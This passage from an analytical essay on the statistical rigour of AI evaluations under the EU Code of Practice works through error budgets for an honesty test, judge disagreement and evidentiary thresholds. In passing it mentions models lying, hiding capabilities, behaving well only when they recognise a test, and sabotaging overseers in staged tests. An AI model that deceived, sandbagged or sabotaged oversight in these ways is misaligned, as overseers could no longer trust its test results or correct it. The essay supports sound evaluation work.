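| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large enough samples, statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, agreement between annotators | Parallel-forms and inter-rater reliability, among other things |
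| External validity | Results can stand in for behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real use, and varied test environments | Validity for a particular use |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Reproduction by outsiders, or release of data and code to the AI Office | Test-retest reliability |

Under this scheme, consistent results from repeating a single prompt show only that the measurement is reproducible. Large changes in the results when testers reword or reformat the prompt are evidence against its internal validity.

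The Code introduces its examples with "may be shown by, e.g.", so no single one is compulsory. It also does not state how many runs, scenarios, wordings or judges a provider should use, which confidence level to report, or what reliability coefficient would be too low. It does give specific numbers elsewhere, calling for at least 256-bit encryption of unreleased model parameters, suggesting that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and requiring providers to keep documents for ten years.

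There is a reasonable case for leaving the statistical requirements open, because the chapter covers multiple-choice benchmarks, simulated attacks and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and no single sample size would suit them all. But the results are hard to compare. GovAI makes this complaint about biological risk evaluations, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers.

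A scoring choice that looks technical can matter a great deal, as an example from Martino Lena shows. When OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra was able to do, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous ability. In a test of whether a model obeys its overseers, the same refusal might be good or bad, and someone has to decide which before calculating a rate.

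The Code requires testers to bring out a model's capabilities and propensities as fully as the best methods allow, partly so that a model can't hide what it can do. This is clearly right for capabilities. But a tester who tries every available trick to make a model lie learns whether it can be made to lie, while a customer usually wants to know how often it lies unprompted. The Code also requires tests to match the expected conditions of use, which is more helpful for most propensities. A provider could report results from both kinds of test, as long as it labelled them.

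### Statistical guidance from elsewhere

Providers can find more specific advice in voluntary technical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, report how they ran the test and qualify their claims accordingly.

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on a test's fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the larger population of questions the test is supposed to represent. Many developers' reports don't clearly separate the two. The margin of error is usually wider for generalized accuracy because it has to account for chance in which questions the testers chose.

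*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommends the usual correction for clustered results when several questions concern the same passage of text. On some popular benchmarks, this more than tripled the standard error. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes variation caused by differences in question difficulty, and calculating beforehand how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

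These documents are consistent with the Code but easier to apply, because they explain how to calculate the margin of error that the Code only implies. They were written mainly for benchmarks of ability, but the arithmetic works equally well for dispositions.

### A worked test design

Suppose a provider wants to report its model's average honesty score in situations like those its customers create. Each run of the test receives a score from 0 to 100. Scores vary because some scenarios tempt the model to lie more than others, because different wordings of a scenario get different answers, and because the model doesn't always answer the same prompt in the same way. In this invented example, the variances (squared standard deviations) are

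- 400 between scenarios;
- 90 between wordings of the same scenario;
- 250 between runs of the same wording.

If the provider uses *S* scenarios, *W* wordings of each and *R* runs of each wording, all chosen at random, then

standard error = √(400/*S* + 90/(*S* × *W*) + 250/(*S* × *W* × *R*))

The provider can afford 1,000 runs. The table compares three ways to use them.

| Design | Scenarios | Wordings of each | Runs of each wording | Sum under the root | Standard error |
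| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 10 | 1 | 100 | 40 + 9 + 0.25 = 49.25 | 7.0 points |
| Broad | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 + 0.18 + 0.25 = 4.43 | 2.1 points |
| Broadest | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.9 points |

All three designs reduce the error from random variation between runs to 0.25. In the narrow design nearly all the remaining error comes from having only ten scenarios, and running them another thousand times each would not help. If the model's average score is 80, the narrow design gives a 95% interval of about 66 to 94 and the broad design gives about 76 to 84. (With only ten scenarios, a careful statistician would widen the first interval by another 2 points at each end.)

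An analyst who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report a standard error of less than 1 point for either the narrow or the broad design. For the narrow design, the correct standard error is about eight times larger.

If the provider claims only that the model averages 80 on the narrow design's ten prompts, variation between scenarios and wordings no longer adds to the standard error, which is √(250/1,000), or 0.5 points. NIST's distinction applies here too. The same data estimate the model's average on those ten prompts to within about 1 point, but its average across customers' conversations only to within about 14.

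The provider can find the standard error without knowing the three variances. It can average the scores for each scenario, take the standard deviation of those averages and divide by the square root of the number of scenarios. In the broad design, the averages would have a variance of about 400 + 90/5 + 250/10 = 443, and so a standard deviation of about 21. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 2.1.

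On these figures the broadest design is the best, and a provider with 1,000 good scenarios should use them. But writing a realistic scenario takes far more work than running it again. The broadest design also runs each scenario only once, so the provider couldn't tell how much of the variation came from wording and how much from chance. The broad design lets the provider separate the two, which is useful evidence for internal validity because it shows how much a change of prompt matters.

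### Adding judges and updates

The 2.1 points don't include scoring error. Suppose that judge models differ in strictness, with a variance of 9, so that a typical judge's average score is 3 points above or below the average of all judges. If one judge scores every run, adding more runs can't reduce that judge's error. Using several judges reduces only the part of the error they don't share, as with repeated IQ tests.

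New versions of the model add variation. Suppose the average score shifts from one version to the next with a variance of 16.

| Sources of error added to the broad design | Variance added | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.1 points |
| One judge | 9 | 3.7 points |
| Three judges with independent errors | 3 | 2.7 points |
| Three judges that share half of their error variance | 6 | 3.2 points |
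| The same three judges, with the claim extended to the next version | 6 + 16 | 5.1 points |

Using a single judge reduces the test's reliability more than everything else in the test combined. Even the figures for three judges are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that judges are too strict as often as they are too lenient. To correct for leniency that all the judges share, the provider would need people to score a random sample of the transcripts.

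The last row also makes the measurement look better than it is. A developer changes its model on purpose, so the next version is not a random draw from a population of versions and might shift the score much more than past versions did. It makes better sense to limit the claim to a named version and test again after each change. The Code supports this, because when a deliberate change requires a new report, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

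To meet the Code's wording on external validity, the provider could draw its 100 scenarios from records of real use and state how the tests differ from that use. For internal validity, it could report results separately for each prompt wording and each judge, publish the agreement between judges and human raters, and keep the scenarios out of training. It could then give the AI Office the prompts, code, settings and logs, and have an outside team repeat the test. Even with these steps, the model might behave well only because it recognised the test, which would bias the score without widening the margin of error.

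### Thresholds or disclosure

Fixed performance thresholds are one way to settle how good a measurement must be. Every provider would know the requirement in advance, and an office with 40 people could check a number faster than it could assess an argument. The US Energy Department's instruction to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in its solicitations is a step in this direction.

A minimum reliability coefficient would be a poor choice of threshold, because the coefficient depends on how much the models being compared differ. If each model faced its own random set of scenarios, the coefficient would be the variance in the models' true scores divided by that variance plus the error variance. For the narrow design, whose error variance is 49.25:

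- if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, the coefficient is 100/149.25, or 0.67;
- if the standard deviation is 15, it is 225/274.25, or 0.82.

Heilbrun's minimum reliability coefficient for tests used in court is 0.80. This coefficient rises when the models compared differ more, so a provider could pass just by comparing its model with much worse ones. A maximum standard error would avoid this problem, but the rule would also have to specify which situations the claim must cover. Otherwise, a provider could test its model on only ten prompts and report an error of 0.5 points.

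Setting a pass mark for the score itself is also difficult because someone must choose the scenarios. A model that scores 95 on easy scenarios may be less honest than one that scores 80 on hard ones.

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor who works on evidence and technology, would instead require measures of reliability that people can understand. Such measures suit courts because a jury has to decide how far to believe a result, and a bare "pass" doesn't help it do that. Few jurors could interpret a coefficient of 0.82, but most could follow a statement that the model scored 80, that another set of similar scenarios would probably have given a score between 76 and 84, and that one grader scored it 5 points lower than another.

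Martino Lena takes a similar position on the EU Code for a different reason. She thinks the technology moves too fast for regulators to set fixed standards. She proposes that the AI Office instead keep a public list of the points where providers must make judgements that are not purely technical, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Providers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, so that officials could see which providers made unusual choices.

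Disclosure works only if somebody acts on what is disclosed. American lawyers seldom challenge psychological tests, even badly reviewed ones. A regulator is a more expert reader than a jury, but it must still eventually decide whether a model may stay on the market, and it needs some standard to do so.

The Code's safety margin is a workable compromise. Each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must leave a margin for uncertainty in the assessment. Suppose a provider has said that an honesty score below 75 would be unacceptable, and it requires the whole 95% interval to be above 75. Its model scores 80. With the narrow design, the model fails because the interval goes down to 66. With the broad design, the interval goes down to 75.9 if the provider ignores error from judges, so the model passes, but it goes down to 73.7 with the three judges that share half of their error,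 so the model fails. The provider can then improve the test or the model. Because a poor measurement makes the criterion harder to meet, nobody has to set a minimum sample size.

That arrangement works only if the provider sets the criterion before it sees the result and the AI Office is willing to reject a lax one.

### Evidence for reassurance and evidence for action

A high standard of evidence can also protect AI companies rather than the public. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that if governments demand strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI, they will neglect real risks while the evidence accumulates. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay action. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, so a government that waits for proof may depend on the companies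 to provide it. The paper recommends rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks.

This is a strong argument against holding regulators to the standard of a good psychological test when they try to prove that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't justify accepting weak evidence from a company that says its model is safe. If three staged tests out of 50 show a model sabotaging its overseers, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%. That estimate is much too imprecise for a company to file as its model's sabotage rate, but the three results are ample reason for the AI Office to ask questions.

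The Code mostly follows this division. Its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully assess, and the provider must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company that wants to release the model. The Act requires stronger evidence before the Commission takes its strongest steps. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If it also applied that standard to its first questions, it would have the problem that Casper and colleagues describe.

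The amount of testing needed should also depend on what could go wrong. A 2026 article in *Science* argues for proportionate evaluation, and under the Code, the degree of scrutiny and the detail of reports should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Small companies may send shorter reports. Between full assessments, providers may use lighter tests that need not meet the Code's requirements on rigour.

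An objection to making testing proportional to risk is that nobody knows how large a risk is until someone has measured it. A company could assume its model is low-risk, test it lightly, find little and treat the result as confirmation. It is safer to base the amount of testing on how much harm the model would cause if it misbehaved, which a company can estimate from the model's capabilities and the access its users will give it. A model that drafts emails for people to check needs less evidence of honesty than one that runs a company's security systems overnight.

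A thousand short conversations cost little to run, but 1,000 agent sessions that each last many hours are expensive. A provider can therefore start with a small test and extend it only if the score is close to the requirement. With the variances used above, running each of 30 scenarios once gives a standard error of about 5 points, before any error from judges. That is precise enough to show that a model scoring 50 falls short of a requirement of 75, but a model scoring 80 would need the larger test.
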